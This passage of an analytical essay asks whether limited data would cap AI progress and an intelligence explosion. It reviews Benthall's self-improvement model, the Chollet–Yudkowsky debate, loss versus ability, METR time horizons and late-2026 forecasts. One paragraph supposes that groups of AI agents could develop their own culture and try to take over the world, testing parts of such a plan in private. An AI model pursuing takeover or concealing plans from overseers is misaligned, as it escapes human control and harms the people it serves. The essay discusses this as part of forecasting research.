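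Prediction can replace some measurements. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) notes that finding one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while a free database now offers 200 million structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Measuring them all at that price would cost $20 trillion. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, so it made new use of past experiments. Knowing a protein's structure also doesn't settle what it does in the body, and Hall notes that researchers have to make the protein and test a predicted function in a living system.

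Robots can run some experiments around the clock. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. More money could pay for more robots to run more experiments at once, but it can't shorten every experiment. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Researchers can finish sooner by measuring something that changes earlier, such as the size of a tumor, but they need evidence from longer trials to know whether that change predicts survival.

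## Whether limited data would cap AI progress

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so slow laboratory work holds that field back less than it holds back medicine. Some forecasters therefore expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster, in what people call an intelligence explosion. Skeptics answer that limited information rules out such a rapid rise. Put together, their argument has five premises:

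1. Becoming more intelligent largely means predicting better.
2. A system that only rewrites its own program gets no new information about the world, so its predictions soon stop improving.
3. Collecting more data is slow, and each further unit improves predictions less.
4. Small improvements in prediction bring only small improvements in ability.
5. People already predict nearly as well as the available information allows.

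Few skeptics rely on all five claims. The last would be enough alone if it held for every important task. Otherwise, the argument also depends on the other four. The first is close to a definition, and people on both sides accept it. Sotala, who thinks AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, also treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will best achieve a goal.

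### Benthall's model of self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives a formal version of the argument. It starts from an equation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. If the system does its own research, O grows with I. Bostrom's intelligence explosion follows if R stays constant, but Benthall points out that R might rise, because a system would find the easy improvements first. In the table, O is proportional to I. Benthall discusses constant and proportional recalcitrance, and the other two cases follow from the same equation.

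| Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | Exponential |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | In proportion to the square of time |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | By the same amount each year |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | In proportion to the square root of time |

The equation is therefore consistent with almost any outcome until someone measures R. Even linear growth could be fast if the yearly increase were large.

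To find out how R behaves, Benthall looks at prediction and models the system as an agent that follows Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gives a hypothesis H before seeing any data, and P(H | D) is the probability it gives H after seeing the data D. Such an agent could get better at predicting in four ways.

| What improves | Benthall's limit | What the model leaves open |
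|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Exact use of Bayes' rule | How far real systems are from exact |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware | How much faster better algorithms would run on it |
| The prior | The agent cannot deliberately improve it | Whether a designer could give the next system a better one |
| The data | None | How hard more data are to get |

An agent that rewrites its own program can improve only its accuracy and speed, and both have limits. Benthall concludes that to improve further, a system would mainly need better hardware and data, and that people worried about AI should turn to policy on who can collect and store data. Benthall acknowledges that this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

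The limits are real, but the model doesn't show how near they are. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to every hypothesis a computer program could express is Solomonoff induction, which no machine can carry out. A real system will therefore always fall short of perfect accuracy. The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that even experts can badly misjudge how much better an algorithm could be.

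Benthall treats the prior as unalterable because it is whatever the agent did not learn from data. This is true of one idealized agent, but AI developers routinely change their systems' priors. The strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues used works much like a prior that favors small parameters, and they found the best setting by testing. A strict Bayesian could reply that the researchers and their models together form one larger agent, which made better use of its data. This would count the gain as better accuracy instead of a better prior, but an AI system that designs its successor could still make the same gain.

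In the data row, which matters most, Benthall lists no limit and calls the difficulty unknown. The second premise is true of a system with no access to the outside world. But an AI system that can browse the web, run experiments and talk to millions of users has that access, so the argument depends on how slowly it would learn from these sources.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence can't grow far beyond its surroundings. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language. People with very high IQs don't achieve proportionally more, which Chollet takes as evidence that "our environment, not our brain" is the bottleneck.

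Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) One of Chollet's arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that almost all of those possible problems have no pattern, while the real world has many. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

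(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule's estimated chance of heads starts at 50% and rises to 83% after four heads in a row. Over 200 flips of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's total loss is only about 3 bits more than that of someone who knew the bias from the start. The extra loss is also about 3 bits on a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn. A general method can therefore do well in many environments with little extra loss.

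Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience, but denies that this means it needs a lot. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. He also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since both depend on their environment.

*Limits to Learning* responds to both points. Drawing on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, it argues that people outdo chimpanzees because each generation copies what earlier ones discovered. Even a clever person invents almost nothing alone, so people depend on the stock of discoveries they can copy. Arctic explorers starved where the Inuit lived well because the explorers didn't know how to build igloos or hunt the local animals, and generations of Romans used clumsy numerals without inventing a zero. The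 essay treats Go as a special case because self-play supplies unlimited data about a game whose rules people made up, and nothing similar supplies data about the physical world.

The essay is right about Go, but the same now applies to mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the answers. Its claim about chimpanzees is weaker. The essay puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none", but Sotala notes Bostrom's observation that animals fail to reach human abilities even when people train them intensively. The essay's explanation is that chimpanzees lack the human drive to imitate. But that drive is a property of the learner, so two learners with access to the same culture can end up with very different abilities.

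The culture argument also applies differently to AI than to a child. A language model starts with much of what humanity has written down, and one copy can pass on what it learns to thousands of others without years of schooling. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem pooled their ideas in this way. *Limits to Learning* says that groups of AI agents could indeed develop their own culture, and calls this the main danger. It expects the process to be slow, because nobody can do something unprecedented in the real world, such as taking it over, without first trying and visibly failing. This is reasonable for plans that depend on unrecorded facts, but a system could test many parts of a plan with little effort or in private.

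Yudkowsky also estimates that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could not do new experiments in physics or biology, AI research would speed up perhaps 50-fold. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a 50-fold speedup implies that only about 2% of the work consists of computer runs and other steps that faster thinking can't shorten. If the share were 20%, the speedup could not exceed fivefold. So his disagreement with Chollet is partly about the size of this share, which someone could measure.

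### Does a small gain in loss mean a small gain in ability?

As training text grows, a language model's loss falls smoothly but more and more slowly. The fourth premise is that the model's ability will therefore also improve more and more slowly. This premise fails because loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them require difficult reasoning.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and the answer is equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers. A model that can only guess has a loss of about 10 bits on that token, while one that can solve the problem has almost none. Averaged over all the text, the difference is 0.001 bits per token. Chinchilla's loss was about 2.8 bits per token, so going from solving none of these problems to solving all of them would lower the loss by less than 0.04%. Doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower the loss about 40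 times as much.

Models tend to learn common patterns first, because those reduce the loss most. They therefore learn much of the hardest reasoning during the last fractions of a bit of loss reduction, along with obscure names, dates and quirks of formatting. A slightly lower loss might reflect a major new ability or better recall of trivia.

Long tasks magnify small differences further. If a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it, the length a model can manage depends on how rarely it makes mistakes:

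| Chance of a mistake at each step | Average loss per step (bits) | Steps completed with 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 693 |

The second improvement lowers the loss by a tenth as much as the first but adds ten times as many steps. This assumes that the loss measures the probability the model gives to the correct step, and that mistakes are independent. A system that detects and corrects its mistakes could complete even more steps.

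METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something similar. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from that year's revised data that it was growing about tenfold a year, doubling in under four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

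The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

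Estimates from everyday work give much shorter task lengths. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with reports of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation for September 2026 was that AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. At the same success rate, Naam's estimate was about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI (133 times shorter) and about 9 minutes for work inside Google (177 times shorter).

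OpenAI's agents do better when they are allowed to fail more often. They completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If independent mistakes were the only cause of failure, a system that completes half of its two-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks lasting about 40 minutes, rather than 80% of tasks lasting 12 minutes. The agents probably can't do some short tasks at all. Udinmwen's figures fit this, since the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

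These measurements refute the idea that ability must rise slowly because loss falls slowly. They don't show that the small falls in loss caused the gains, because developers were also adding reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. They also leave out the resources each gain required, and Toby Ord found that each step in reinforcement learning can take many times more than the last. If every doubling of task length took ten times as much computing power, going from one-hour tasks to half-year tasks would take about ten doublings and ten billion times the computing power. Developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, and *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, when it no longer would be. Such a slowdown would come from a shortage of money and chips rather than of information.

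### Are people near the ceiling?

One reason to think limited data would cap AI progress is Chollet's point that people with very high IQs achieve only somewhat more than others. Perhaps even greater intelligence wouldn't achieve much more. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains share one design and differ little in size or speed. Einstein's brain, for example, wasn't 100 times larger than anyone else's or 10,000 times faster. The range of human intelligence is therefore weak evidence about what greater intelligence could achieve. Before AlphaGo Zero, the range of skill among human players would likewise have been a poor guide to how well Go could be played.

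How much limited data would hold AI back depends on the field, because uncertainty has different causes. More intelligence would help most in mathematics, where answers follow from what people already know. It would help less in forecasting the weather weeks ahead, where the starting measurements are too imprecise, and least in predicting a child's grades, where nobody recorded many of the relevant facts.

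Some fields may look less predictable than they are because, as Sotala argues, their experts get poor feedback. Personnel selectors, for example, rarely learn how the candidates they rejected would have done. An AI system could combine the outcomes of millions of hiring decisions. It might then find predictive information that people miss in applications, or establish that applications contain very little of it.

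AI research is partly mathematics and programming and partly an experimental science. People are evidently not near the limit of how well it can be done, since Kim and colleagues got noticeably more out of the same training text just by increasing weight decay, a setting that researchers routinely adjust.

Even where people predict almost as well as possible, a system could be superhuman in other ways. Sotala describes Bostrom's distinction between a *quality* superintelligence, which thinks better than people, a *speed* superintelligence, which thinks faster, and a *collective* one, which combines many minds. A ceiling on accuracy limits only how much better a system can think. A thousand copies of a competent engineer, each working at ten times human speed, would do the work of 10,000 engineers even if none of them made better decisions than a person would. So even if the fifth premise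 is true of a task, the amount of that task done by AI could still rise rapidly.

### How the dispute enters the forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

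The largest single piece of evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speedup by November had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

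The forecast contains no estimate of how much information remains to be learned. Its methods extend trends in researchers' productivity, in the share of tasks that AI automates, and in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added coding speedups and revenue to METR's time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding. A data shortage would appear in such trends only after it had begun to slow them. METR's estimate is therefore evidence that no shortage had stopped progress at Anthropic by October. Extending the trend assumes that none will do so in 2027, although Villalobos and colleagues forecast that public human-written text could run out by then.

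*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles and observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the part of the report most relevant to limited data. Much of the public evidence comes from an index of benchmark scores, which may rise faster than the ability to do research.

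*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by Epoch AI that measured this ability more directly. AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

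We can learn little from this result about limits on information. Human researchers had found the technique, so it was possible to discover, and the agents could gather evidence by experiment. They failed more because of the ideas they tried or how they tested them than because they lacked information. The result is good evidence against the claim that those models could replace researchers, but only weak evidence about their successors, and it covers a single technique. It also suggests that a better reasoner with the same opportunities would have done much better, whereas we would expect little improvement if data were the main constraint.

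Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar weakness in newer models. Epoch AI tested six of them on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Again they lacked judgment, since they could have tried a second approach with the material they already had.

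Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's November results are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

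Limited information may explain part of this gap, although it constrains training more than the tasks themselves. A program that checks proofs can give a model reliable feedback millions of times a day, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. A company running 1,000 research projects at once would get only 1,000 such results a year. That is very little by the standards of reinforcement learning, but far more than a human scientist sees in a career, and some scientists develop good judgment anyway. How quickly AI closes the gap therefore depends on whether it can learn as much from each result as they do.
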